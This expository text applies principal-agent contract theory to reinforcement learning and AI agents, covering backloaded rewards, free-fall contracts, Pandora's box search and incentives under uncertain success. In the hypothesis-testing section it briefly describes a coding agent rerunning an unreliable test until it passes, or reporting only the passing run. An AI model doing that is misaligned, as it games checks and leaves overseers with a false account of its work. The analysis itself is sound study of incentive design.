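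Extra effort raises output and therefore the agent's value, so the agent chooses the effort that maximises Ya − h(a). To get effort a, the principal must set the sensitivity Y equal to h′(a), the added disutility of a little more effort. In Sannikov's numerical example, h(a) = 0.5a² + 0.4a, so Y must equal a + 0.4, which is 0.9 for an effort of 0.5. With r at 0.1, each unit of unexpected output moves the agent's value by 0.09. More effort requires larger swings in that value, and the principal has to compensate a risk-averse agent for them.

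The relationship ends when W reaches either of two points, the lower of which is zero. The agent can always get at least zero by making no effort, and any chance of future pay would let it get more than zero without working. So the only way to deliver a value of exactly zero is to stop paying permanently, and then the agent has no reason to work.

At the high point, the principal already owes the agent so much money that motivating it with more would cost more than its work is worth, so the principal pays it a constant income and lets it retire. This point may disappear if extra money never loses its value to the agent, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Similarly, a training algorithm that maximises average reward does not give extra reward less weight as the total grows.

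### Late reward and early endings

Under limited liability, the principal cannot fine an agent for a bad result. It can only take away reward the agent was expecting, and the largest penalty is to end the task, which takes away all of it. This penalty is stronger when the agent expects more future reward, which is a reason to postpone reward.

In Sannikov's model, the agent is on probation while its value is low, and the principal pays it nothing. Because the principal isn't paying down what it owes, the agent's value tends to rise, away from the point where the relationship would end. In the numerical example, this value tends to rise throughout. Although the value starts near the bottom, the agent is more likely to retire at the high point than to finish with nothing.

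Backloading increases when the agent has a better outside option, because lower pay at first moves the agent's value away from the point at which it would quit. Backloading also increases when the principal can offer promotion. But an outside option also limits how much the agent can lose, so the principal has to make current pay respond more to current results. Sannikov cites the car-glass company Safelite, where productivity rose by 44% when piece rates replaced a system that relied on dismissal and promotion. He suggests the long-term incentives from dismissal and promotion may have been weak in that job.

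Late reward motivates effort only if the reward depends on results. An agent whose reward will rise whatever it does has no more reason to work than one whose reward stays flat.

Ending the task also gives up valuable work, so the principal may be tempted to renegotiate, as with the bonus for two successes. The threat works only if the principal can commit to it in advance.

### Payments in a Markov decision process

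Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act, usually represents a task as a Markov decision process. The task consists of states, and the chances of moving to each next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The expected total reward from a state onward is the state's value, so continuation value is already a standard quantity in the field.

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the principal can offer a new set of payments in each state. The payments must be the principal's best choice in every state, given what will follow. This rules out threats the principal would not want to carry out.

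Their method alternates between updating the agent and updating the principal. The agent learns its best response to fixed payments by Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that each action will lead to. The principal then treats the agent's response as fixed, learns which action it wants in each state, and calculates the smallest payments that induce that action. If both solve their problems exactly, a task of T steps needs at most T + 1 rounds. The solution spreads backwards from the last step, because the agent's best choice at any step depends on what it can earn afterwards.

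Ivanov and colleagues first tested the method on randomly generated trees of decisions. When the agent responded perfectly, the learned payments brought the principal within 1–2% of the best possible result, even though the principal chose the right action to induce in only about 90% of states. The errors were probably in states that the agent rarely reached or that mattered little.

They then used the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. An agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Their combined reward is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone, but agents that learn to maximise only their own reward take coins of both colours. The principal learned payments that raised the combined reward to the level of fully cooperative agents, and these payments came to just over 30% of that reward. New agents trained from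 scratch under these payments did about as well and followed the principal's recommendations in 80–90% of states. Payments that added up to the same amount but were a constant proportion of the coins' value worked much less well.

The Coin Game shows that well-placed payments can change what reinforcement learners do in a complicated task. It doesn't test moral hazard, because the principal sees both agents' actions and can pay for them directly.

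### What the principal gains from threats

Ivanov and colleagues calculate what the principal loses by giving up threats. In their two-step example, the principal pays 1 for each good outcome, which leaves it with 1 on average and the agent with 0.2. If it could commit to paying nothing at the second step after a bad first outcome, a payment of 0.9 for a good first outcome would be enough. The principal's average would then rise to about 1.06, and the agent's would fall to 0.1. (Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04, which leaves out the good outcomes that occur by luck when the agent isn't working.) They prefer to avoid threats because an agent can reach the punished state through bad luck or by trying a wrong action while it is still learning.

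Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, allow the principal to commit. Payments that depend only on the current state and step are then not always the best, because they are the same whether or not the agent arrived by the desired route. The principal needs to remember only one extra number, the agent's continuation value, as in Spear and Srivastava's result. Bollini and colleagues call this number a promise. An efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal scheme that uses promises, whereas finding even a nearly optimal scheme without memory is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

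### A principal that has to learn

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, study a principal that doesn't know the task in advance and improves its payments over T episodes. The agent is far-sighted, so it may accept a loss at one step to reach a state where it expects more rent. This makes it hard to tell which payment caused which action. Wu and colleagues therefore vary the payments at one step while keeping all later ones fixed. The continuation values after that step stay the same, so any change in the agent's action there must come from the new payments.

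They measure the principal's regret, its total shortfall compared with using the best scheme from the first episode. If the principal knows the agent's costs, its regret over T episodes grows roughly in proportion to √T, so a hundred times as many episodes cuts the average shortfall per episode to about a tenth. If it doesn't know the costs, their general bound on regret grows as T^(2/3), and the same increase in episodes cuts the bound on the average shortfall only to about a fifth.

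These results depend on favourable conditions. The agent knows the task perfectly and responds to each episode's payments as if it would never meet the principal again, so it doesn't try to mislead the principal. Seeing the agent's action after paying also helps the principal learn. Regret is measured against the best scheme without threats, so a principal with low regret may still earn less than one that can commit.

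Learning is harder if the principal sees only results and faces agents with unknown costs and abilities. According to Dütting and colleagues, regret over T rounds can grow as slowly as T^(2/3) if the principal uses only linear schemes, which pay a fixed share of the result's value, because setting the share slightly too high reduces the principal's payoff only slightly. With general schemes and ten possible results, no method can guarantee better than about T^(11/12). At that rate, a hundred times as many rounds would cut the average regret per round by only about a third.

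### An agent that learns from past payments

All of these agents look ahead, but *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) considers one that learns from past rounds. In each round, the agent adds up what each action would have earned over all previous rounds and nearly always chooses an action with one of the highest totals. Several common learning algorithms behave like this, and Guruganesh and colleagues call them mean-based.

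In their example, a success is worth 1 to the principal. Medium effort costs the agent 1/6 and succeeds half the time, while high effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds. With a fixed share, the principal can keep at most 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds. It can do this by giving the agent either 1/3 of the value of each success, which leads to medium effort, or 2/3, which leads to high effort.

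Suppose instead that the principal pays just over 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing after that. The table shows what each level of effort would have earned the agent in total.

| After round | No effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

The agent chooses high effort for the first 600 rounds. When pay stops, the total for high effort falls fastest, so the agent switches to medium effort. The total that medium effort built up earlier keeps it above doing nothing until the last round. The principal keeps 200 from the first half and 300 from the second, for a total of 500. The agent earns 100 and then loses it. A planner would have stopped working at round 601 and left the principal with 200.

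Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, if the principal can use only linear shares, no other way of changing the share over time is better for the principal than a scheme of this form. They call it a free-fall contract because the agent drops through lower and lower levels of effort once pay stops. If the principal can also change the shape of the scheme, it can sometimes do better. In one case found by computer search, a more complicated sequence earned at least 0.764 per round, compared with at most 0.753 for the best free fall.

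### When both sides gain

The agent doesn't always lose from this. A small version of a construction by Guruganesh and colleagues has five levels of effort.

| Effort level | Average value | Cost to agent | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 7/8 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.5 | 15/16 |
| 5 | 32 | 29 | 31/32 |

More effort creates more value after costs, but the principal keeps 1 per round at every level because the share it must pay also rises. If level 1 is worth slightly more than the table shows, the best fixed share is about 1/2, and the agent earns nothing.

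The best free fall pays the agent a 31/32 share for the first 77% of rounds and nothing for the rest. During the unpaid rounds, the agent drops from level 5 to 4, 3 and then 2, where it ends the run. The principal averages 2.22 per round and the agent 0.5. The high share pays for a lot of work that would not be worthwhile for the principal under any fixed share, but the principal recovers the cost from the valuable work the agent does unpaid at the end. The agent earns the same average as it would from a fixed share equal to the average share over the whole run, which is 3/4 here. It gains because it would otherwise have received a share of only 1/2.

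More careful learning algorithms also check, for each action they have used, whether they would have done better by always replacing it with some other action. A principal facing such an agent cannot do better than the best fixed scheme. This protects the agent in the 1,200-round example if the fixed share would have been 2/3, but in the five-level example the agent would lose its gain.

### If the principal does not know when the task will end

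The principal has to time the drop in pay. If the 1,200-round task stopped at round 600, the principal would have kept 200, no more than with a fixed share. If the task continued to round 2,400, the agent would stop working after round 1,200, and the principal's average would fall to 0.21 per round, below the 0.33 from a fixed share.

Guruganesh and colleagues show that the possible gain shrinks as the principal becomes less certain how long the task will last. Suppose it knows only that the longest possible length is some multiple of the shortest. For any percentage gain over the best fixed share, no scheme can guarantee that gain at every possible length once the multiple is large enough. The principal profits by using up the agent's record of good pay, and it can rebuild that record only by paying again. If free fall helps when the length is known, some small gain is still possible for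 any finite multiple.

### Is a trained policy a planner or a learner?

During training, a policy is a learner, because the algorithm adjusts it using rewards for trajectories it has already produced. A promise about later training does not change those rewards. If a developer removed a reward halfway through training, the policy would probably continue the rewarded behaviour for a while, much like the agent in free fall. The length of the delay would be calculated differently, because a mean-based learner weights all past rounds equally, while training methods usually rely on recent trajectories.

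If the reward scheme stays the same, training can produce a policy that acts like a planner within each trajectory. Reward at the end makes the earlier actions that led to it more probable, so the policy can learn to work at the first step for a reward at the last. But it has to discover that reward by experience. In the two-step task with a bonus of 4 for two successes, working at the first step isn't worthwhile for a policy that never works at the second, because it would add 0.5 to the expected bonus at an effort cost of 1. It becomes worthwhile only once the policy has learned to work at the second step after a success. With a linear share slightly above 2, working is worthwhile at either step from the start.

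The difficulty grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten such steps, ends at the first failure and gives reward only for completing all ten. A policy that has not yet learned to work reaches the last step about once in 262,000 attempts. A planner, by contrast, can work out that the final reward is worth the effort before ever receiving it. Backloading is therefore much less attractive in training than in employment, especially since its main benefit is to save rent, and a developer that rewards with scores gains nothing from that saving.

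A model whose parameters no longer change after training cannot learn from broken promises the way Guruganesh and colleagues assume, although it can react to what it has seen in the current conversation. A promise in the prompt affects the model's effort only if the model considers it when choosing what to do. Some models in Malenfant's game responded to stated rewards almost exactly as the theory predicts, and others did not. But each choice in that game was a single decision with a stated reward, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model would work through fifty unrewarded steps for a reward promised at the end.

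## Paying an agent that can keep trying

In many tasks, the agent makes several separate attempts, sees how each one turns out and hands in only the best. A recruiter interviews several people to fill one post, and a coding agent can write four versions of a function and submit the fastest. Effort here means continuing to try, so the reward scheme matters mainly because it affects when the agent stops.

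### Pandora's rule

The standard model comes from Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Pandora faces closed boxes, each holding a prize of unknown value. She knows the odds for each box and pays a fee to open it. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

Each box has a reservation value z, which is the number that satisfies

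E[max(X − z, 0)] = c,

where X is the prize and c is the fee. If Pandora already holds a prize worth exactly z, the average improvement from opening the box equals the fee, so she doesn't mind whether she opens it. Her best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation value first and work downwards. She stops once her best prize is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed.

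Weitzman's example is a firm that can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves the firm either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. On its own, alpha is worth 62.5 on average after costs and omega only 28. But omega's reservation value is 140, because 0.2 × (240 − 140) = 20, while alpha's is 70, because 0.5 × (100 − 70) = 15. The firm should therefore try omega first. (These figures leave out the original example's discounting for delay, which narrows the difference but doesn't change the order.)

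If the firm starts with alpha, it will go on to omega whatever happens, because even a saving of 100 is below omega's reservation value of 140. If it starts with omega, it has a one in five chance of avoiding alpha's cost of 15. Starting with omega is therefore worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, explains a similar example in the same way: opening the riskier box first tells the searcher more about what to do next. A box's poor results don't affect its reservation value, so omega's would still be 140 if a failed omega saved 50.

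To see why no other policy does better, suppose that Pandora could open boxes for free but had to give up any part of a prize above its box's reservation value. On average, the two changes cancel out if she keeps every prize that exceeds its reservation value. If she passes one up, she does worse in the real problem than in this one. Her average payoff therefore can't exceed the average of the highest capped prize, and Pandora's rule always picks that prize. In the example, the highest capped prize is 140 a fifth of the time and otherwise 70 or 55, which averages 78.

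The rule assumes that the searcher must open a box before taking its prize. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) lets the searcher take a box unopened, which saves the fee but risks a disappointing prize. This option can change both the order in which the searcher opens boxes and when it stops. A coding agent faces this kind of choice when it can submit a program without running it.

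### How a linear share affects persistence

Now suppose the agent can make as many attempts as it likes. Each attempt costs it 0.02 and produces a result whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal pays the agent a fixed share *a* of the quality of the result it hands in.

If the best result so far has quality z, another attempt beats it with probability 1 − z, by an average of (1 − z)/2. The agent is indifferent about trying again when

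a(1 − z)²/2 = 0.02, or z = 1 − √(0.04/a).

It stops at the first result better than this, which takes 1/(1 − z) attempts on average.

| Agent's share | Stops at quality | Attempts | Average quality | Principal keeps | Agent's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 3.5 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
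| 1 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 |

An agent that keeps the full value stops once quality reaches 0.8, which takes five attempts on average. With a quarter share, it stops at 0.6, after an average of two and a half attempts. The principal does best with a share of about 0.15, at which the agent makes fewer than two attempts on average. A larger share would bring better work, but the principal would have to pay it on the whole result, including the quality the first attempt would have produced anyway.

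The agent decides when to stop based on the ratio of the cost of an attempt to its share of the value. With a quarter share and a cost of 0.02 per attempt, it behaves as if it kept all the value but each attempt cost 0.08. A developer that trains a model on quality minus a charge per attempt sets this ratio directly and keeps all the value. If the charge is four times the true cost, the policy that scores best stops once quality reaches 0.6, when it should continue until 0.8.

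### Paying only for good results

With a linear share, the principal wastes money on results it would rather the agent threw away. *Designing Exploration Contracts* (Hoefer, Schecker and Schewior, 2024) shows that a principal that can see which option produced the result should pay only the part above that option's reservation value, calculated as if the principal were doing the search itself.

In the repeated-attempt example, the principal could give the agent any quality it achieves above 0.8. An attempt then earns the agent 0.02 on average, which equals its cost. The agent keeps trying until it passes 0.8, because it breaks ties in the principal's favor. The principal keeps 0.8, compared with 0.63 under the best linear share. A bonus of 0.1 for reaching 0.8 gives both sides the same average payoffs. Coasting after the threshold was a problem when every step added to the result, but here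 the agent should stop at 0.8 because another attempt would cost more than it was worth.

Neither scheme leaves the agent any rent. In the earlier examples, an agent that made no effort could still get lucky and collect the bonus, so the principal had to pay extra to make working more attractive than relying on luck. Here, an agent that makes no attempts has nothing to hand in, so it can't get paid by luck.

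This works only if the principal has accurate information. If attempts really cost 0.03, a bonus of 0.1 for reaching 0.8 no longer covers the cost of trying, and the agent does nothing. The agent also does nothing if no attempt can exceed 0.75. A linear share of 0.15 would still leave the principal about 0.58 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. Linear shares have the same advantage in Carroll's model, where the principal doesn't know all of the agent's options.

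### Finding the best scheme

The principal's problem is harder when the options differ, because the reward scheme also affects which ones the agent tries and in what order. *Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) studies how quickly a computer can find the best scheme. In the model, the agent has n options and there are m possible results. The principal sees only the result the agent hands in.

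With independent options, the best linear share can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n and m. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) explains the geometry behind the method. Under a given policy, the agent's payoff is its share times the average value of the result, minus the average cost. This payoff is a straight line when plotted against the share. The agent chooses the policy with the highest line, so as the share rises it switches to policies with steeper lines, which have higher average value and higher average cost. Between two switching points, the agent's behaviour stays the same and a higher share only pays it more, so the best share is always at a switching point.

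In the two-technology example, the agent does nothing if its share is below 0.19. From 0.19 it develops only alpha, and from 0.52 it tries omega first and turns to alpha if omega fails. The principal keeps 62.5 on average at a share of 0.19 and 52.5 at 0.52, so it chooses 0.19 and the agent never tries omega.

The agent's policy changes only when two reservation values cross, which changes the order, or when a reservation value crosses the payment for some result, which changes when the agent stops. Ezra and colleagues show that each reservation value, as a function of the share, is a convex line made of at most m straight pieces. Such lines can cross only a limited number of times, so the number of switching points grows no faster than n²m, even though n options have n! possible orders. A computer can therefore check them all.

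A general scheme sets a separate payment for each of the m results, so it can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. Flat surfaces divide this space into regions where the agent behaves differently, and the best scheme is at a corner where m of the surfaces meet. When m is fixed, the number of corners is polynomial in n, the number of options, but it can still be large. For ten options and three results, the proof gives upper bounds of about 6,600 surfaces and nearly 50 billion corners. It is an open problem whether a fast method exists when the number of results can also grow.

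General schemes can leave the principal with more. In the technology example, the principal can pay 30 for a saving of 100 and 100 for a saving of 240, with nothing for any other result. These payments exactly cover the average cost of each option. The principal then keeps 78, the most anyone could get from the search, instead of 62.5.

The gap can also be much larger. Ezra and colleagues construct a task with two kinds of success, which the principal can tell apart but values equally. If a success is worth 1, each option's cost equals its probability of producing the first kind. Paying 1 for the first kind and almost nothing for the second therefore covers the cost of every option, and the principal keeps nearly all the value of the second kind. A linear share has to pay equally for both. The later options succeed more often but have thinner margins, so a share high enough to make one of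 them worthwhile overpays for all the earlier ones. With ten options, paying differently for the two kinds earns the principal about three times as much as the best linear share, and this ratio grows in proportion to the number of options.

Pashkovich, Skitsko and Xing (2026), in *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids*, let the agent submit several results at once. The best linear share remains easy to find if the principal accepts a fixed number of results or limits the number from each category. Finding it becomes intractable if the options are links in a network and the principal will not accept redundant links. Calculating what the principal earns then requires the probability that two points in an unreliable network are connected, a well-known hard counting problem.

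### Attempts that fail together

All these results assume independent attempts. A language model that misreads a problem once may well misread it again, so its attempts are likely to be correlated. Ezra and colleagues prove that when attempts are correlated, it is NP-hard to find a scheme that guarantees the principal any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff. This holds even if the only possible outcomes are success and failure.

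The proof uses two kinds of task that are hard to tell apart. In both, each ordinary attempt succeeds in 1/k of the possible situations. In the first kind, some set of k attempts covers every situation without overlap, so one of them must succeed. In the second, the attempts always overlap, and no set of k covers more than about 63% of situations. Each ordinary attempt costs 1.5/(k + 1), and the agent also has a method that always works but costs nearly as much as a success is worth.

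In the first kind of task, the agent spends on average three quarters of the value of a success before it succeeds, so a share of 3/4 is enough and the principal keeps 1/4. In the second, ordinary attempts aren't worth making at any share, so the principal has to pay for the method that always works, which leaves the principal almost nothing. A fast way to find even a roughly good scheme would therefore distinguish the two kinds of task, and distinguishing them is NP-hard. The theorem is about the worst cases, and many practical tasks may be much easier.

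### When the odds are unknown

Pandora knows the odds for every box, but someone sampling answers from a language model usually doesn't. The common approach is best-of-N sampling, which generates a fixed number of answers, scores each with a reward model (a program trained to rate answers) and keeps the highest-scoring one. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer as a box and learn the reservation value while sampling. Their program deliberately overestimates this value, refines the estimate as scores come in, and stops when the best score exceeds it. Because some prompts get much higher scores than others, the program compares each score with that of a very good answer to the same prompt. On two standard datasets, it matched the average score of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer answers.

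The program, not the model that writes the answers, determines when to stop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Pandora's rule saves computation, but it doesn't show how a model would respond to an incentive to keep trying.

### When a good result may be luck

Pandora sees the true value of each prize, but a reward model's score or a passed test is only evidence of quality. An agent that can keep trying may get a high score or a pass for bad work. If a broken program passes an unreliable test 5% of the time, an agent that can rerun the test 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to show the principal.

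*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) begins with a single test. A company can pay $10 million for a trial that approves useless drugs 5% of the time and effective ones 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and runs the trial. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless. The regulator therefore can't choose a safe error rate without knowing how much approval is worth. Bates and colleagues propose limiting the reward according to the strength of the evidence, so that a company with a useless drug can never expect to earn more than the trial costs.

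*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to an agent that watches the evidence build up and stops when it likes. Suppose a useless drug helps at most half of patients. The company pays $10 million to enter, and its potential reward starts at the same amount. Each patient who improves multiplies the reward by 1.4, and each who doesn't multiplies it by 0.6. For a useless drug, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the company can't profit on average, however it chooses when to stop. For a drug that helps 70% of patients, the multiplier averages 1.16.

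The running product of these multipliers is an e-process, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for a useless drug, no matter when the agent stops. Chugg and colleagues show that a scheme that pays at the end deters companies with useless drugs if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

If the regulator pays along the way and can't take money back, it has to allow for evidence that rises by luck and later falls. For a useless drug, the chance that the evidence ever reaches a level L is at most 1/L, so a payment of r at that level costs the regulator at most r/L on average. The regulator can offer any set of milestone payments whose r/L values add up to no more than the entry cost. The table shows two such schemes, based on ones that Chugg and colleagues simulate.

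| Evidence reaches | Greatest chance for a useless drug | Early-weighted payment | Late-weighted payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | $16 million | $2 million |
| 4 | 1/4 | $4 million | $4 million |
| 8 | 1/8 | $8 million | $64 million |

A company with a useless drug can expect at most $10 million from either scheme. The drug that helps 70% of patients will almost certainly reach all three levels in time, which pays $28 million under the first scheme and $70 million under the second. Backloading helps here because strong evidence separates good drugs from useless ones better than weak evidence does. The drawback is delay, which matters more to an impatient company.

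When all the reward comes at the end, the agent has to choose when to collect it. Chugg and colleagues assume that it values the logarithm of the reward and discounts later rewards. For the drug that helps 70% of patients, each new patient adds 0.082 to this logarithm on average. If waiting for one more patient reduces the value of the reward by 1%, waiting stops being worthwhile when the logarithm reaches about 8.2, which takes around 100 patients. If waiting reduces the value by 10%, the company collects after about ten. As in Pandora's problem, the agent stops when the expected gain from one more attempt no longer outweighs what it would lose by continuing. In simulations, this rule came close to the best possible policy for agents that discount later rewards only slightly, but did worse for those that discount them heavily.

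The guarantee depends on the regulator counting every result. A company that could run trials in private could defeat it by reporting only the lucky ones, and a coding agent could do the same by reporting only the test run that passed. The model also has no cost per patient after entry, so an agent on milestone payments never has a reason to stop. One version of Bates and colleagues' scheme includes a cost for each round, but that version has a fixed maximum number of rounds.

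Bad submissions are also harder to deter when each attempt costs less. With a $10 million trial and a $1 billion prize, the regulator can approve up to 1% of useless drugs before testing them becomes profitable. If an AI agent can produce and submit a solution for $1 and the prize is $10,000, the principal can accept at most one bad solution in 10,000, unless it charges an entry fee.

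## Delay, deadlines and milestones when success is uncertain

In most of the search tasks in the last section, the agent knew the odds, and a failed attempt had no bearing on the next one. In research or debugging, it may be unclear whether the task is possible at all. Each failure then makes success look less likely, so the principal has to offer more for the next attempt. An agent that expects this can gain by putting off work, even if it is perfectly patient and always sticks to its plans. (Present bias, which the next section covers, is a separate cause of delay.)

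### How delay can pay

Suppose a task has a 0.5 chance of being feasible. The agent can make one attempt in each of two periods. Each attempt costs the agent 1 and succeeds half the time if the task is feasible, but never if it isn't. Neither side discounts the future, and the principal can't see whether the agent has made an attempt.

The first attempt has a 1 in 4 chance of success, so a prize of 4 covers its cost. If it fails, the chance that the task is feasible is only 1 in 3. A second attempt therefore has a 1 in 6 chance of success, and the prize has to be 6.

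But 6 is the right prize only for an agent that has already failed once. An agent that secretly did nothing in the first period has learned nothing, so its chance of success in the second is still 1 in 4, and it expects to gain 6/4 − 1 = 0.5 from working then. To make working in the first period equally attractive, the principal has to raise the first prize from 4 to 6.

Allowing a second attempt therefore costs the principal more than the second prize. If success is worth V, the second attempt adds V/8 on average. The principal pays the second prize one time in eight, which costs 0.75 on average, and the extra 2 on the first prize one time in four, which costs another 0.5. The principal gains only if V is above 10, although the attempt is worth its cost whenever V is above 6.

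The agent gains from waiting only because a failure would have given evidence about whether the task is feasible. If the task were known to be feasible, a prize of 2 would be enough in both periods, and the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

A developer that trains a model with scores can avoid the problem by raising the scores, which takes no extra resources. If training deducts 1 per attempt and gives 4 for success in the first period and 6 in the second, the best-scoring policy skips the first period. If training instead gives 8 in both periods, the best-scoring policy makes both attempts.

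### Investors and innovators

The principal may also find it hard to refuse a second attempt. If V is 8, the principal does best to offer a prize of 4 in the first period and then stop. But after a failure, it would gain by offering a prize of 6 for another attempt, since it would have a one-in-six chance of keeping 2. An agent that expects this offer does nothing in the first period.

*The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) studies this problem over a long series of funding rounds. In each round, an entrepreneur asks an investor for money and either invests it in the project or pockets it. Nobody knows at the start whether the project can succeed, and failures after honest investment make both sides more pessimistic. The investor can't commit to future funding decisions. In relationship financing, the investor sees whether the entrepreneur invested the money but can't prove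 it in court, while in arm's-length financing the investor doesn't see how the money was used.

Being able to see the entrepreneur's choice creates a problem for the investor. If the entrepreneur pockets the money, both sides know that they have learned nothing and that the project is as promising as before, so the entrepreneur can ask for another round on the same terms. Suppose each round provides 1, and the entrepreneur values each round 10% less than the one before. Pocketing the money in every round would be worth 10 to the entrepreneur, so honest work has to be worth at least as much.

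As failures build up, the project's expected value becomes too small to cover both this reward and the investor's costs. The investor can respond by funding only some rounds, chosen at random. If it funds a quarter of them, pocketing the money is worth only 2.5. Funding therefore slows over time and becomes rare as the project nears abandonment.

An investor that can't see the entrepreneur's choice assumes that the entrepreneur invested the money. With the probabilities from the two-period example, its estimate of the probability that the project is feasible falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 after successive rounds without success, whether or not the entrepreneur worked. So the entrepreneur can't return to the original terms, and funding ends by a fixed date, as it would if the investor had committed to stop.

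Under this commitment, the investor must pay the entrepreneur an information rent, because an entrepreneur that has secretly pocketed the money is more optimistic than the investor, like the agent that did nothing in the first period and then faced a prize of 6. Funding can also speed up over time under this arrangement. Frequent funding near the end tempts the entrepreneur to postpone investment at the start, so the investor may begin slowly if the project is promising enough to last many rounds.

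Funding ends too early under both arrangements. In an earlier version of *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2001) concluded that arm's-length financing is always better because the value of commitment outweighs the information rent. The summary of the published version describes a trade-off between commitment and information rent but doesn't repeat this ranking.

An AI provider that charges by the token resembles the entrepreneur, since it earns more the longer a task goes on. A customer that reads the agent's logs and keeps approving more budget resembles the relationship investor. A spending limit fixed in advance would let the customer commit to stopping while still reading the logs.

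### Full effort followed by a cutoff

In the previous sections, promised future reward usually made current work cheaper to motivate, because the agent lost that reward if it failed. Here success ends the task, so the agent collects future rent only after a failure. The more the agent can expect to earn after a failure, the more the principal has to pay for success now. Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, call this a dynamic agency cost. In the two-period example, the rent of 0.5 from the second attempt added 2 to the first prize.

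The principal therefore wants to make the project's future less attractive to the agent. Hörner and Samuelson's principal also provides the funds and repeatedly decides whether to continue. In the most efficient outcomes, the agent works at the maximum rate at first, and then the relationship switches to the worst future both sides would still accept. This concentrates effort at the start, when the project is most promising, and leaves the agent little to gain by delaying.

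This pattern is quite different from the gradual slowdown in relationship financing, although the cause is the same. Which one is more realistic probably depends on whether the two sides can renegotiate. Bergemann and Hege show that the slowdown survives renegotiation, but a future that is bad for both sides might not.

### When the agent's ability is also hidden

Unlike the investor, the principal in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) can commit to a scheme for the whole project and, because there is no limited liability, can charge the agent an entry fee. Halac, Kartik and Liu also complicate the problem by assuming that only the agent knows how able it is.

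If the principal knew the agent's ability, it could sell the project to the agent for its full expected value, and the agent would persist for exactly as long as it should. If the principal could see the agent's effort instead, it could pay the cost of each attempt. Both schemes are efficient, so the loss arises only when ability and effort are both hidden.

To see why, suppose that success is worth 8 and that an attempt on a feasible task succeeds 50% of the time for an able agent and 40% of the time for a less able one. Both should make a second attempt if the first fails. The principal designs one scheme for each kind of agent, but an able agent can pretend to be less able and take the scheme designed for less able agents.

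| Attempts allowed for the less able agent | Prize | Entry fee | Less able agent's gain | Able agent's gain from the same scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two | 6.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.42 |

The able agent must earn at least the amount in the last column, or it would take this scheme instead of its own. Allowing the less able agent a second attempt creates 0.16 of value but raises the able agent's rent by 0.17. If more than about 49% of agents are able, the principal does better by stopping less able agents after one attempt. Above 71%, the principal does best by turning them away. The able agent still makes both attempts, which fits the general result of Halac and colleagues that only the less able agent stops too early.

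A pool with more able agents can therefore produce fewer successes. In the example, raising the proportion of able agents from 48% to 50% lowers the average success rate from 35% to 29%, because the principal cuts the less able agents' second attempt.

The efficient number of attempts doesn't always rise with ability. A more able agent is more likely to succeed on each attempt, but its failures are also stronger evidence that the task is impossible. If success is worth 12, an agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts on feasible tasks should try up to twice, one that succeeds in 50% should try up to three times, and one that succeeds in 90% should try only once. So a more capable AI model should sometimes give up sooner than a weaker one.

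The best scheme for the less able agent can pay more for later success. In the original two-period example, both prizes were 6 because the agent was perfectly patient. If the agent instead gives the second period 10% less weight, waiting is less attractive, and the principal can lower the first prize to 5.8. Halac and colleagues find that prizes should rise until the deadline, at least when an able agent should persist for longer than a less able one. The rise is slow enough that the agent has no reason to hide an early success. In the example, an agent that waited to claim 6 in the second period would value it at only 5.4, less than the 5.8 it could claim immediately.

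The principal can get the same effort with penalties. For a perfectly patient agent, an advance of 6 that it must return if both attempts fail is equivalent to a prize of 6 for success. Halac and colleagues compare this to book contracts, in which an author receives an advance and may have to repay it if the manuscript is late or unacceptable.

### When the dispute is over how to work

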